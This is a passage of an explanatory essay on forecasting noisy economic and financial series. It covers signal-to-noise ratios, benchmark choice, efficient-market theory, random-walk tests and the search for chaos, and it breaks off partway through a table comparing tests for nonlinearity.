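# Can a predictable signal be extracted from noisy economic and financial time series?

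## Signal, noise and the benchmark forecast

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity over time, such as the daily close of a stock index, the monthly inflation rate or a country's quarterly output. Central banks set interest rates partly on forecasts of such series, and investment funds pay for forecasts of prices. Yet many of these series look close to random. A year's chart of a share price is hard to tell apart from a running total of coin tosses, and economists still disagree about whether share prices behave any differently. In a 1900 thesis on the Paris exchange, Louis Bachelier modelled prices as what economists now call a random walk, a series whose next change nobody can predict from its past. The best forecast of tomorrow's value is then today's value, plus any constant drift.

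People who forecast prices usually work with the return, which is the percentage change in a price over a period. A share that goes from 100 to 103 in a month has a return of 3%. Many researchers instead use the change in the logarithm of the price, which is 2.96% in this example; the two measures are nearly equal for small moves. The excess return is the return minus the riskless interest rate, which is roughly what a short-term government bill pays.

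### Splitting a value into two parts

Call next month's return y. Before the month begins, a forecaster holds some information, such as past prices, interest rates and company accounts. Let f be the average value of y given that information, which statisticians call the conditional mean, and let ε be whatever is left over:

y = f + ε

Here f is the signal and ε is the noise. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, start from this equation in their work on how much of a signal a model can learn. The noise averages zero whatever the information happens to be, because any other average would already belong to f. It follows that f and ε are uncorrelated, and the variance of y splits cleanly:

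Var(y) = Var(f) + Var(ε)

R² is the share of a series' variance that a forecast explains. A forecaster who knew f exactly would achieve the population R², Var(f)/Var(y). No model that uses the same information can exceed this value, and real models fall short of it because they must estimate f from limited data. Dividing the numerator and denominator by Var(y) shows that the signal-to-noise ratio, Var(f)/Var(ε), equals R²/(1 − R²), where R² is the population value.

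Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017) discuss which signal-to-noise ratios are realistic in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, because other statisticians had been testing their methods on simulated data with ratios of 2 to 10. A ratio of 6 means an R² of 86%, which Hastie and his coauthors call unheard of in noisy observational data. In their experience, 20% is more typical. For financial returns, they say that even an R² of 2% would be huge and could bring considerable trading profits.

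If an index's monthly returns have a standard deviation of 4%, their variance is 16 in squared percentage points. With a population R² of 1%, the signal accounts for 1% of that variance, or 0.16, so its standard deviation is 0.4%. The noise accounts for the other 15.84, so its standard deviation is 3.98%. A forecaster who knew the signal exactly would therefore make errors with a standard deviation of 3.98%, against 4% for one who forecast the average return every month.

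| Population R² | Signal-to-noise ratio | Standard deviation of a perfect forecaster's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.005 | 3.99% |
| 1% | 0.010 | 3.98% |
| 2% | 0.020 | 3.96% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 3.58% |
| 50% | 1 | 2.83% |

Suppose the average monthly return is 0.5% and the perfect forecaster expects 0.9% this month. If the noise follows a bell curve, the outcome will fall outside the range from −3.1% to 4.9% about one time in three. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which investors call the information coefficient, is the square root of R², here 0.1. A plot of two years of these perfect forecasts against outcomes would show no obvious pattern.

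### Noise relative to what?

The split between signal and noise depends on what the forecaster knows. If a fund buys data on card payments that explain a further 1% of the variance of the same returns, the variance of the fund's noise drops from 15.84 to 15.68. The index has not changed, but some of what is noise to everybody else is now signal to the fund. Hendry (2005), in *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting*, proves more generally that forecasts from a smaller set of information can still be right on average but have larger errors, and that a later investigator may find information that explains part of an error nobody could previously predict.

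This is why Diebold and Kilian, in *Measuring Predictability*, say that a question like "Are exchange rates predictable?" is about the usefulness of a particular information set. They would also ask how predictable a series is instead of whether it is predictable, and they insist on stating the horizon. For US private investment spending, they compare the error of a short-horizon forecast with that of a ten-year forecast. On that measure, predictability is close to 80% one quarter ahead, 20% one year ahead and roughly nil beyond two years.

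The equation doesn't show that the link between the information and f can change, for instance when a country lets a fixed exchange rate float. In *Unpredictability in economic analysis, econometric modeling and forecasting*, Hendry and Mizon (2014) therefore separate ordinary random variation from freak observations and from unexpected shifts in the whole distribution. A population R² of 1% in one period may not hold in the next.

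### Fitting the past and forecasting the future

A forecaster estimates f from past data, which also contain noise. Suppose a researcher regresses ten years of monthly returns, 120 of them, on 24 columns of random numbers. Although the columns are unrelated to returns, least squares fits the coefficients that best match the past, and the in-sample R², the R² on the data used for fitting, is on average 24/119, or about 20%. On new months, the same coefficients only add random errors to each forecast, and the expected squared error is about a quarter larger than that of a plain historical average. Fitting coefficients to noise in this way is called overfitting.

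Forecasters therefore test on data that they did not use to fit the model. In a rolling test, they fit the model up to some date, forecast the next month, move the date forward and repeat. Such tests can easily suffer from look-ahead bias, the use of information that nobody had at the forecast date. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, warn against smoothing or rescaling a whole series before dividing it into fitting and test parts, because the early values then depend partly on later ones.

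The usual score in such a test is the out-of-sample R²:

out-of-sample R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of the benchmark's squared errors)

The benchmark is the simple forecast that the model has to beat. As *The out-of-sample R²* (2023) explains, the statistic therefore compares two forecasts, and it can fall below zero without limit. For returns, the usual benchmark is the average of past returns, so the score shows whether a model can beat "someone who just expects that returns will always be the same," as *Non-Stationary Dividend-Price Ratios* (2019) puts it. Models often can't. According to *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026), only one predictor from a standard set, the dividend-price ratio, had robust forecasting power out of sample, and all the others scored below zero.

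The choice of benchmark matters a lot because the signals are so small. Suppose, as before, that an index has an average return of 0.5% a month and a standard deviation of 4%. A forecaster who predicts 0.5% every month can't tell one month from another, and scores zero against the true average. Against a benchmark of zero return, the same forecaster scores about 1.5%, which is more than the entire signal in the worked example. But the historical average isn't always the harder benchmark to beat, because it has estimation error. With these numbers, it takes more than 64 months of data before the historical average can be expected to beat a forecast of zero. For a single share with the same average return and a standard deviation of 10%, it takes more than 400 months. This is why *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) warns that the historical mean often predicts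 excess stock returns less accurately than a forecast of zero.

Leaving out the benchmark is worse than choosing a poor one, because ranking models against each other doesn't show whether any of them is worth using. In *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026) used five large US shares to compare neural networks trained on each share with time-series foundation models, which are pretrained on many different series and then applied to new ones. The pretrained models won eight of the ten tasks. However, only two pairings of model and share (Chronos on Amazon and Moirai-2.0 on Google) showed a statistically significant improvement over a forecast of zero return, and that was before any correction for the number of pairings tested.

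### Levels and changes

Many published forecasts predict the price itself rather than the return, and R² is badly misleading for these forecasts. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) forecasts the closing level of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, one day ahead over 966 trading days from September 2021 to July 2025. Even the simplest forecast, that tomorrow's close will equal today's, had a correlation of 0.9973 with the outcome, which is an R² of about 99.5%.

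The forecast also contains no information about returns. When the forecast for tomorrow is today's price, the error is the whole price change. This amounts to predicting a change of zero every day, which explains none of the variation in daily changes. The forecast still explains nearly all the variation in the level of the index because its errors are small relative to that variation. The typical daily error was 53.16 index points, while the level had a standard deviation of roughly 700 points over those years.

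Any long random walk behaves this way. Over T steps, the expected variance of its level is about T/6 times the variance of a single step, so the R² of the no-change forecast is about 1 − 6/T. For a running total of 966 coin tosses, that is 99.4%, almost the same as the S&P 500 figure.

Sitaula and Opitz then gave five linear models and 24 neural network designs the previous close along with volatility, interest rates, unemployment and other indicators. All of them tracked the index with correlations around 0.997, but the lowest average error was 53.97 points, compared with 53.16 for the no-change forecast. This is good evidence that a high correlation with the index level does not show forecasting skill, but weaker evidence that daily returns hold no signal. A forecast with an R² of 0.5% for daily changes would reduce the error only to about 53.03 points, a gain smaller than the scatter between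 repeated training runs of the same network. When Sitaula and Opitz averaged several networks and formally tested the result against the no-change forecast, neither was significantly more accurate.

Such models can look excellent when they aren't compared with the no-change benchmark. Sitaula and Opitz estimate that three common habits (smoothing the test prices, omitting that benchmark, and reporting only the best of many training runs) can together turn a true error of about 55 points into a reported error of about 34. Charts don't reveal the problem, because the no-change forecast appears as the price line shifted one day to the right. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that readers notice the small horizontal gap between the lines, although the error is the vertical gap.

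Regressing one random walk on another can mislead a researcher in the same way. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the example of the French CAC 40 index and the Dow Jones between 1995 and 1999. A regression of one index's level on the other's gives a high R², but the relationship may be spurious because both series behave like random walks. The usual remedy is to use changes in the indices instead of their levels.

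### Mean, direction and size

So far the target has been the conditional mean, the natural choice for a forecaster who wants to minimize squared errors. For absolute errors, the best forecast is the conditional median. A forecaster may also care about other things.

Directional accuracy, the share of forecasts that get the sign of the change right, needs a benchmark just as R² does. If monthly returns are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 4%, a forecaster who always says "up" is right about 55% of the time. A weak signal raises that accuracy only slightly.

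The size of a return can be predictable even when the return itself is not. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 2% after calm months and 6% after turbulent ones, with the same average in both cases. The population R² for the return is then zero, but a forecaster can still usefully predict how volatile next month will be. Hendry describes this as predictability in variance without predictability in mean, and it is common in financial markets, where large moves tend to follow large moves. Calling a price "unpredictable" is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies what is being forecast.

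Investors usually judge trading based on a forecast by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average excess return divided by the standard deviation of excess returns. An average excess return of 0.5% a month with a standard deviation of 4% gives a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.125. If monthly returns are independent, multiplying by the square root of 12 gives an annual ratio of about 0.43. *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* (Lo, 2002) showed that this conversion does not hold in general and that the ratio is subject to estimation error, so a Sharpe ratio is hard to interpret without its period.

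### Three views of the noise

Disagreement about forecasting is largely about what ε contains. Defenders of efficient markets hold that competition among traders removes any forecastable pattern from prices, leaving f flat apart from the reward for bearing risk. Others think that economic series are chaotic. In their view, fixed rules generate the series, tiny differences in starting conditions grow exponentially, and the apparent noise is structure that a forecaster could use only over short horizons, if at all. A third group believes that the series contain a weak signal and a lot of real noise, and that someone with enough data can learn part of the signal.

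The camps disagree first about whether a poor forecasting record means that there is no signal or that nobody has found it yet. They also disagree about how to estimate the signal-to-noise ratio and how to tell a small edge from luck. Even people who accept that an edge exists disagree about how small it can be and still be profitable, and how long it lasts once others know about it.

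## The case that market prices cannot be forecast

If traders knew that a share would rise by 5% tomorrow, they would buy it today until the price had risen so far that no unusual gain was left. If they expected a fall, they would sell. Either way, the price would move today instead of tomorrow. On this view, prices look random because traders forecast well enough that only unexpected news can move the price again.

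Burton Malkiel, an economist who popularized the idea, concedes in *Potshots at the Efficient-Market Theory and Why They Miss* that profitable opportunities sometimes appear. But he thinks traders quickly eliminate them once they become known, and that no person or institution has yet shown a long, consistent record of finding them after adjusting for risk.

### Samuelson's proof

Paul Samuelson turned this intuition into a theorem in 1965, in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*. He worked with futures contracts, which fix a price today for a commodity that the seller will deliver later. Delcey sets out the steps of the proof in *Samuelson vs Fama on the Efficient Market Hypothesis*. Let P be the market price of wheat on the delivery date, and let Yₜ be the futures price on day t.

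1. On the delivery date the futures price must equal P. Otherwise traders could buy wheat at the lower price and immediately sell it at the higher one.
2. Before that date nobody knows P. Samuelson assumes that traders know how likely each possible value is, and that competition among them pushes the futures price to the average of those values given today's information: Yₜ = E[P | Iₜ].
3. Tomorrow they will do the same with whatever they have learned by then, so Yₜ₊₁ = E[P | Iₜ₊₁].
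4. Today's best guess of tomorrow's estimate is today's estimate. Traders who expected to raise their estimate tomorrow would already have a reason to raise it today. Therefore E[Yₜ₊₁ | Iₜ] = Yₜ.

Mathematicians call a series with this last property a martingale. Suppose wheat will cost $6 at harvest if the rains fail and $4 if they come, and the two outcomes are equally likely, so the futures price is $5. Next week's weather report will put the chance of drought at either 80% or 20%, which will move the price to $5.60 or $4.40. The two reports are equally likely, so the expected change is zero, even though the price is certain to move.

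The proof holds even if the market price of wheat itself is predictable. That price could rise every spring and fall after every harvest, and the price of a contract for delivery on a particular date would still be a martingale, because traders would have accounted for the seasonal pattern from the start.

Samuelson later applied the same reasoning to shares, replacing the price at delivery with expected future dividends. He also allowed for a steady average gain, since investors would not hold shares they expected to return nothing.

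The argument depends on its second step, which is an assumption about traders. The rest is probability theory. Delcey recounts that Samuelson warned that the theorem did not prove that real competitive markets work well. Samuelson also pointed out that randomness does not prove competition. For example, a monopolist who sells at a fixed price to many independent customers might see sales that resemble a random walk.

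### Fama's three forms

By the early 1960s several economists had shown that a random walk described share prices well, but they did not yet have a theory to explain why. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, gave what became the standard explanation, that a market is efficient if prices always "fully reflect" available information.

As he immediately admitted, nobody can test a definition that general. So he compared the actual return r with the return that investors require for holding the share, given some set of information Φ:

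z = r − E(r | Φ)

In an efficient market z averages zero whatever Φ contains, and no trading rule that uses only Φ can be expected to earn more than the required return. Fama called this a "fair game". He then sorted the evidence by what goes into Φ:

- **Weak form:** Φ contains past prices and returns. If this form holds, studying price charts is useless.
- **Semi-strong form:** Φ contains all public information, such as earnings announcements and stock splits. An investor who reads company accounts then has no advantage either.
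- **Strong form:** Φ contains everything that anybody knows. Even company insiders could not profit from their knowledge.

Fama found no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms and only limited evidence against the strong form. But he called efficiency "an extreme null hypothesis" and did not expect it to be literally true. It would certainly hold if trading and information were free and everyone agreed on what the information meant, but no real market meets these conditions. He thought a market could still be close to efficient if enough investors had ready access to the information and none of them could consistently make better judgments about it than those already reflected in the price.

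### Patterns that traders notice

In *Markets are Anti-Inductive*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky (2009) similarly argues that the scientist's habit of expecting a repeated pattern to continue loses money in markets, because other people have seen the pattern too. If house prices have risen by 10% a year for as long as anyone remembers, buyers will keep bidding them up until they are high enough to fall. To earn more than the going rate for a given risk, an investor has to know something that other investors don't.

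His example is a tendency of the Dow Jones index to fall on Fridays and rise on Mondays, which he says disappeared after someone published it. He gives no data for this, and how quickly published patterns fade is an empirical question.

Yudkowsky also jokes that if everyone has watched a coin land heads nine times in a row, the odds on the next toss are probably back to fifty-fifty. A commenter on the essay corrected the joke in a way that illustrates Samuelson's point. If nobody knew the coin's bias beforehand, a standard rule puts the chance of another head at ten in eleven, so a contract that pays $1 if the next toss is heads should sell for about 91 cents. The coin is still biased and predictable, but anyone who buys the contract at that price can expect no profit.

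Another commenter objected that knowledge removes a pattern only if someone can make money by trading against it. Two shares in the same company will still have nearly the same price however many people notice. Rules and costs can also allow a pattern to persist. According to *A Simple Counter Example to the Random Walk Theory*, the usual argument assumes that speculators can sell short (sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less) as easily as they can buy. Under the New York Stock Exchange rules the article describes, the lender of the shares kept the proceeds of the sale and paid no interest on them, so a short seller gained only if the share's total return was below zero. If everyone expected a share to return 2% when similar shares returned 8%, short sellers could not profit by correcting its price.

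### Returns that vary with risk

Efficiency is a weaker claim than "prices follow a random walk". In Fama's terms, a random walk requires the whole distribution of returns to be the same whatever investors know, while efficiency requires only a fair game, which restricts just the average return. Traders can often forecast that next month will be turbulent, which is consistent with efficiency.

The average return can vary predictably too. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2013), in *Understanding Asset Prices*, its background paper for the economics prize that Fama shared that year, starts from a general pricing formula:

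price = E[m × payoff]

Here m is a discount factor that measures how much investors value an extra dollar in each possible future. It is high in a slump, when money is short. Over a day or two, m is close to 1, so the price is the expected payoff and follows a martingale. Over months and years, m matters. Investors pay less for an asset that does badly in slumps, so they earn a higher average return for holding it, and this extra return can rise and fall with the economy. Sims (1980), in *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices*, likewise points out that asset prices in a competitive market need not be martingales.

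The effect can be as large as the signals forecasters look for. The index from the previous section has an average monthly return of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 4%. If investors require a return of 0.2% a month in calm times and 0.8% in anxious times, and each prevails half the time, the signal has a standard deviation of 0.3% and the population R² is 0.09/16, or about 0.56%. A forecaster could find this signal in a perfectly efficient market, because the extra return in anxious months would compensate investors for holding shares when others are reluctant to.

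This leads to the joint-hypothesis problem. To test whether z averages zero, a researcher needs a model of risk to estimate the return investors required. If returns are high after prices fall, traders may have overreacted and left an opportunity for profit, or the fall may have made shares riskier, so that investors demanded a higher return for holding them. Every test of efficiency is therefore also a test of the model of risk, and a failed test may mean either that the market is inefficient or that the model is wrong.

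The problem is less severe in two situations. Over a few days the reward for risk is tiny, so risk can't easily explain a large predictable return. And two assets with identical payoffs should have the same price under any model of risk. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites Royal Dutch Shell, whose shares traded at different prices in the American and Dutch markets. Such gaps, however, appear where something prevents traders from closing them.

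The reason the signal exists doesn't affect whether returns can be forecast, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to profit from the signal, because an investor can earn a reward for risk only by bearing that risk.

### Why some signal must remain

Fama's ideal conditions included free information. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz asked what happens when information costs money. If prices already reflected everything research could uncover, investors could learn it all from prices, and nobody would pay for research. But if nobody did research, prices could not reflect its findings, and the first investor to do some would profit. So a market where information costs money can't settle at perfect efficiency.

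In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, prices reveal some of the information that investors can buy, but not all of it. Some investors pay for the information and others try to infer it from the price. The inference is imperfect because the supply of shares also varies at random, for instance when people sell because they need cash. More investors buy the information until those who pay for it are no better off, after the cost, than those who don't.

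The model gives a formula for how much signal is left at that point. Let c be the cost of the information and a the investors' aversion to risk, and let payoffs follow a bell curve. Then

signal-to-noise ratio = e^(2ac) − 1

The signal here is the part of the payoff that investors who pay for research know but the price does not reflect. The product ac is an investor's relative risk aversion, which economists often set at around 3, times the cost of research as a share of wealth. If research costs 0.1% of wealth each month, ac is 0.003 and the signal-to-noise ratio is about 0.006, which is an R² of about 0.6%. Halving the cost roughly halves this ratio.

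Real markets are much messier than this, so the number is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that when information costs money, the efficient-market argument leads to a small signal rather than none. It also suggests that investors who pay for the information can forecast returns a little and on average recover its cost, but someone who has only free past prices has no such guarantee.

### Testing the random walk

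Past prices are where the theory is easiest to test. In a random walk, successive changes are uncorrelated, so their variances add up, and a two-week return should have twice the variance of a one-week return. Lo and MacKinlay (1988), in *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*, built a test on this property. For returns over q weeks, measured as changes in the logarithm of the price, the variance ratio is

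VR(q) = Var(q-week return) / (q × Var(one-week return))

A random walk gives a ratio of 1 for every q. To see what a different value means, let ρₖ be the correlation between returns k weeks apart. Then

VR(q) = 1 + 2[(1 − 1/q)ρ₁ + (1 − 2/q)ρ₂ + … + (1/q)ρ_(q−1)]

With q = 2, the ratio equals 1 + ρ₁. A ratio above 1 means that gains tend to follow gains, and a ratio below 1 means that prices tend to reverse. Lo and MacKinlay designed their test to allow for changing volatility, so that calm and turbulent spells alone could not produce a rejection.

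They applied it to 1,216 weeks of US share prices from September 1962 to December 1985. For an index that gave every share equal weight, the two-week ratio was 1.30, so the correlation between one week's return and the next was about 30%. This strongly rejects the random walk, both in the full sample and in each half. Squaring the correlation gives an R² of about 9%, which is far larger than the values in the previous section.

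The result depends heavily on small companies. When Lo and MacKinlay weighted shares by market value, so that large companies dominated the index, the evidence against the random walk was much weaker and came mainly from the first half of the period. With four-week returns, they generally could not reject the random walk for either index.

An obvious objection is that this pattern may come from out-of-date prices, since small companies' shares can go untraded for days. If good news arrives on Wednesday morning, the large companies' prices rise at once, while a share that nobody trades until Thursday still shows an old price at Wednesday's close. The index then seems to rise in two stages, and this week's return appears to predict next week's. Nobody could profit from the pattern, because nobody could have bought at the old prices.

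Lo and MacKinlay estimated how large this effect could be. In their model each share has a fixed chance of going untraded on any day, and true returns are completely unpredictable.

| | Correlation between one week's return and the next | Implied R² |
|---|---|---|
| Observed, equal-weighted index | 30% | 9% |
| Observed, smallest fifth of companies | 42% | 18% |
| Observed, largest fifth of companies | 14% | 2% |
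| Model, 10% of shares untraded each day | 2.1% | 0.04% |
| Model, 50% of shares untraded each day | 17% | 3% |

Even if half of all shares went untraded each day, which Lo and MacKinlay call quite unrealistic, thin trading would produce a correlation well below the observed 30%. But the model gives every share the same chance of trading. In practice the same shares probably go untraded day after day, which would make the effect larger than the table suggests. So thin trading probably doesn't explain the whole correlation, but it may explain more of it than Lo and MacKinlay allowed.

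They also found that the pattern nearly vanishes for single shares. Among 625 companies with complete records, the average correlation between one week's return and the next was −3%, too small to be significant. Movements common to many shares seem partly predictable, but in any one share the noise specific to that company swamps them. To use the signal, a trader would have had to buy a broad basket of small companies and pay trading costs every week.

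Lo and MacKinlay did not conclude that the market was inefficient, because the return investors require may itself vary. That explanation seems unlikely for weekly data. Suppose the index had an average weekly return of 0.3% and a standard deviation of 2%. A 30% correlation between successive weekly returns would give the expected return a standard deviation of 0.6%, so the expected return would be negative in almost a third of weeks. It is hard to see why investors would hold risky shares in weeks when they expected to lose money on them.

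Later evidence fits the idea that competition removes patterns where competition is strongest. Yilmaz (2004), in *Market Liquidity, Capitalization and the Random Walk Behavior of Stock Prices*, repeated variance ratio tests over moving windows from 1962 to 2003. Prices tended to come closer to a random walk as companies grew and their shares became easier to trade, although the relationship weakened over time.

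### Errors too slow to detect

Most tests before Lo and MacKinlay's had failed to reject efficiency, and many economists took this as strong support for it. Summers (1986), in *Does the Stock Market Rationally Reflect Fundamental Values?*, argued that it was hardly any support at all, because the tests would have given the same result in a market that was badly wrong about what shares were worth. He described such a market with two equations:

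pₜ = p*ₜ + uₜ

uₜ = a·uₜ₋₁ + vₜ

Here p is the logarithm of the market price, p* is the logarithm of the fair value and u is the market's error. Each month a fraction a of the error remains and a new random shock v is added. Summers set a at 0.98, so that half of any error disappears in about three years, and gave the error a standard deviation of about 28%. He chose the remaining values so that monthly returns were about as volatile as those of the real market. In this imaginary market, errors account for three quarters of the variance of returns and genuine news for the rest.

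Because pricing errors shrink over time, a high return this month makes a low return next month slightly more likely, but the correlation is only −0.008. With 50 years of monthly data, the standard error of an estimated correlation is about 0.04, five times as large, so the effect is too small to detect. An even chance of rejecting market efficiency at the usual 5% level requires a standard error of about 0.004. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of months, that would take about 60,000 months of data, or just over 5,000 years.

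Tests of how prices respond to news are no better at detecting the errors, because prices in Summers's market respond to genuine news immediately and fully, as they would in an efficient market.

He then supposed that the researcher knew the fair value itself, which is impossible in practice. When the market is undervalued by one standard deviation, the expected extra return is 0.56% a month, while monthly returns have a standard deviation of about 6%. A forecast from the fair value would therefore have an R² of roughly 0.8%. A forecast from last month's return would have an R² of less than 0.01%, so to someone who had only that return, the market would be a random walk for all practical purposes. Even a researcher who knew the fair value would have only about an even chance of detecting the signal in 50 years of data.

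This is a problem for the claim that traders remove any pattern they notice, because they could not notice this one. A speculator who suspected an error would face years of risk while waiting for the price to correct, so would sensibly bet only a little on it.

Summers acknowledged that showing such errors could go unseen doesn't establish that they exist. For evidence, he turned to the few assets whose fair value is easy to work out. Some funds, for example, trade on the stock exchange for less than the shares they own are worth. An earlier study of British government bonds had found that one, the Electricity 3%, was a worse buy than a combination of other bonds for investors at any tax rate. Yet the difference in period-by-period returns was not statistically significant.

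But his model fits weekly returns poorly. Lo and MacKinlay noted that it implies variance ratios below 1, whereas the ratios they measured were above 1. Such slow errors may explain some of the behaviour of share prices, but they can't explain all of it.

Summers did not dispute that it is extremely hard to beat the market using public information, but he objected to the conclusion that prices must therefore be right. The same arithmetic weakens one of the most popular arguments for efficiency, that professional fund managers don't consistently outperform the market. Even a manager who could tell when shares were underpriced would have only about an even chance of proving it after 50 years, and investors usually judge managers over much shorter periods.

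## The case that economic series are chaotic

A series can follow an exact rule, with no randomness, and still look like noise. Mathematicians call such a series chaotic if its values stay within fixed limits while tiny differences in the starting value grow exponentially. If share prices or national output behaved this way, part of what forecasters treat as noise would come from the workings of the economy rather than from outside shocks such as wars and bad harvests. According to LeBaron's *Chaos and Nonlinear Forecastability in Economics and Finance* (1994), the idea had strong intuitive appeal for economists, who by then had been looking for chaos in their data for almost ten years.

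### An exact rule that looks random

The standard example is the logistic map, a formula that gives each value of a series from the one before:

xₜ₊₁ = r·xₜ(1 − xₜ)

Biologists have used it as a simple model of an animal population, where x is the population as a fraction of its maximum and r sets how fast it grows. With r = 2, the population settles at 0.5. With r = 3.2, it eventually alternates between a high value and a low one. With r = 4, it jumps around between 0 and 1 and, from almost any starting point, never repeats. The table shows two populations with r = 4 that start 0.0001 apart.

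| Step | Starting at 0.3000 | Starting at 0.3001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.475 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.010 |
| 12 | 0.554 | 0.147 |
| 14 | 0.046 | 1.000 |

The gap shrinks in some steps and grows in others, but on average it doubles. The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average exponential rate of this growth. For the logistic map with r = 4 it is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. A negative exponent would mean that small differences shrink over time.

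### How far ahead a forecaster can see

Suppose a forecaster knows the rule perfectly but measures the current value with a small error e₀. After T steps the error is roughly

e(T) ≈ e₀ · e^(λT)

If E is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, setting e(T) equal to E and taking logarithms gives the forecast horizon:

T ≈ (1/λ) · ln(E / e₀)

With e₀ = 0.0001, E = 0.1 and λ = 0.69, the horizon is about ten steps. In the example above, the gap first exceeds 0.1 at step 11.

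The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Measuring the starting value 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast horizon by ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 Lyapunov times. For this map that is ten more steps, and a further thousandfold improvement would add only another ten. The formula holds only while the error is small. Once the error is as large as the normal range of the series, the forecast is no better than predicting the long-run average.

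Some people conclude from this that long-range forecasting is hopeless, because no realistic improvement in measurement extends the horizon by much. Others conclude that short-range forecasting should work extremely well. If a forecaster knows the formula and measures the current value with a typical error just under 0.0001, the best forecast has an R² of 96% ten steps ahead. The R² falls to 51% at twelve steps, 7% at thirteen and practically zero at fourteen. With pure noise, it is zero from the first step.

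Ordinary methods would miss all of that. With r = 4, the correlation between values one or more steps apart is exactly zero. If these values were weekly returns, Lo and MacKinlay's variance ratio test, which uses only such correlations, could not distinguish the price from a random walk. Yet someone who knew the formula could forecast next week's return almost perfectly. This is the best argument for taking chaos seriously in economics, because it shows that a long record of failure with linear models doesn't rule chaos out.

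### How to look for chaos in data

Economists don't know the rule, if there is one, and they usually observe only one of the variables it involves. The usual starting point is delay embedding, which treats several past values together as a single point:

(xₜ, xₜ₋τ, xₜ₋₂τ, …, xₜ₋₍ₘ₋₁₎τ)

Here τ is the gap between the values and m is the number of values the forecaster uses. A single photograph of a swinging pendulum shows where it is but not which way it is moving, while two photographs taken in quick succession show both. Similarly, the mathematician Floris Takens proved in 1981 that enough past values of one variable can usually stand in for the unmeasured variables. When each value of the logistic map is plotted against the previous one, the points fall on a parabola, whereas independent random numbers give a shapeless cloud.

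Farmer and Sidorowich (1987), in *Predicting Chaotic Time Series*, turned this into a forecasting method. They looked for past states similar to the present one and used what followed them to fit a local approximation of the rule. The method gave good short-range forecasts of simulated chaotic series and of measurements from turbulent fluids.

Researchers have used three main statistics to decide whether a series is chaotic in the first place.

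To estimate the **correlation dimension**, a researcher computes the share C(ε) of all pairs of embedded points that lie within a distance ε of each other. For small ε, C(ε) is proportional to ε^D, where D is the correlation dimension. Random points fill the space they are in, so D rises with the embedding dimension m, whereas points from a simple deterministic system lie on a lower-dimensional object, so D stops rising. For the logistic map, D stays near 1 however large m is.

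The method needs a lot of data. In a series of 400 random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, with m set to 5, only about 20 of the nearly 80,000 pairs of points will be within 0.1 of each other in every coordinate. At half that distance, fewer than one pair remains on average, which leaves nothing to measure how C changes. LeBaron notes that most macroeconomic series have between 100 and 800 observations.

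**Lyapunov exponent estimates.** A researcher finds pairs of similar past states, measures how quickly they moved apart, and takes the slope of the logarithm of the distance over time as an estimate of λ. But random shocks also push similar states apart. Fernández-Rodríguez, Sosvilla-Rivero and Andrada-Félix (2000), in *Testing Chaotic Dynamics via Lyapunov Exponents*, point out that any standard algorithm will find a positive exponent in pure noise. They suggest checking whether the estimate changes as the sample grows. In their simulations, it stayed about the same for a chaotic series and kept rising for random ones, because a larger sample of noise contains closer pairs that then jump just as far apart.

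**The BDS test.** William Brock, Davis Dechert and José Scheinkman devised this test of whether a series is independent, meaning that its past contains no information of any kind about its future. Pick two stretches of the series, each m values long. If the series is independent, then

P(all m pairs of values are within ε) = P(one pair is within ε)^m

The test measures how far the data depart from this equality. Any kind of dependence can cause a departure, including chaos but also a simple trend or a change in volatility.

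Suppose, for example, that the market has long calm spells and long turbulent spells, equally common, and that the direction of returns is unpredictable in both. Two returns are within half a percentage point of each other 80% of the time if both come from calm spells, and 30% of the time otherwise. The chance for one pair is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 42.5%, so under independence the chance for two pairs in a row would be 18%. The true chance is 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.09 = 23%. With enough data the BDS test will reject independence, even though the series contains no chaos and no signal about the direction of returns.

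Researchers can narrow down why the BDS test rejects independence by fitting a model and testing its residuals. If they remove linear patterns and the test still rejects, the remaining dependence is probably nonlinear. To establish chaos this way, they would have to remove every possible non-chaotic pattern, and nobody knows how to do that.

### A competition between the tests

In 1986 William Barnett and Ping Chen claimed to have found chaos in US monetary aggregates, which measure how much money is in circulation. Other economists disputed this, some with different tests on the same data. Barnett and several colleagues later ran five tests on various monetary series, and the results depended on the test, the length of the sample and the formula for adding up different kinds of money.

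To check how well the tests worked, Barnett, Gallant and colleagues (1997), in *A Single-Blind Controlled Competition Among Tests for Nonlinearity and Chaos*, simulated data from five models and emailed the unlabeled data to specialists in each method. One model was the logistic map with r = 3.57 and no added noise. Two had changing volatility but no predictable direction, one was a nonlinear mixture of past random shocks, and one was linear. They generated two series from each model, one with 2,000 values and one with 380, equivalent to about 32 years of monthly data. The exception to the blind design was the BDS test, which an assistant who knew the answers ran using a standard program.

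| Test | What it looks for | Series of 380 values | Series of 2,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinich bispectrum | One type of nonlinearity | 3 right, 2 wrong | 3 right, 1 wrong, 1 ambiguous |
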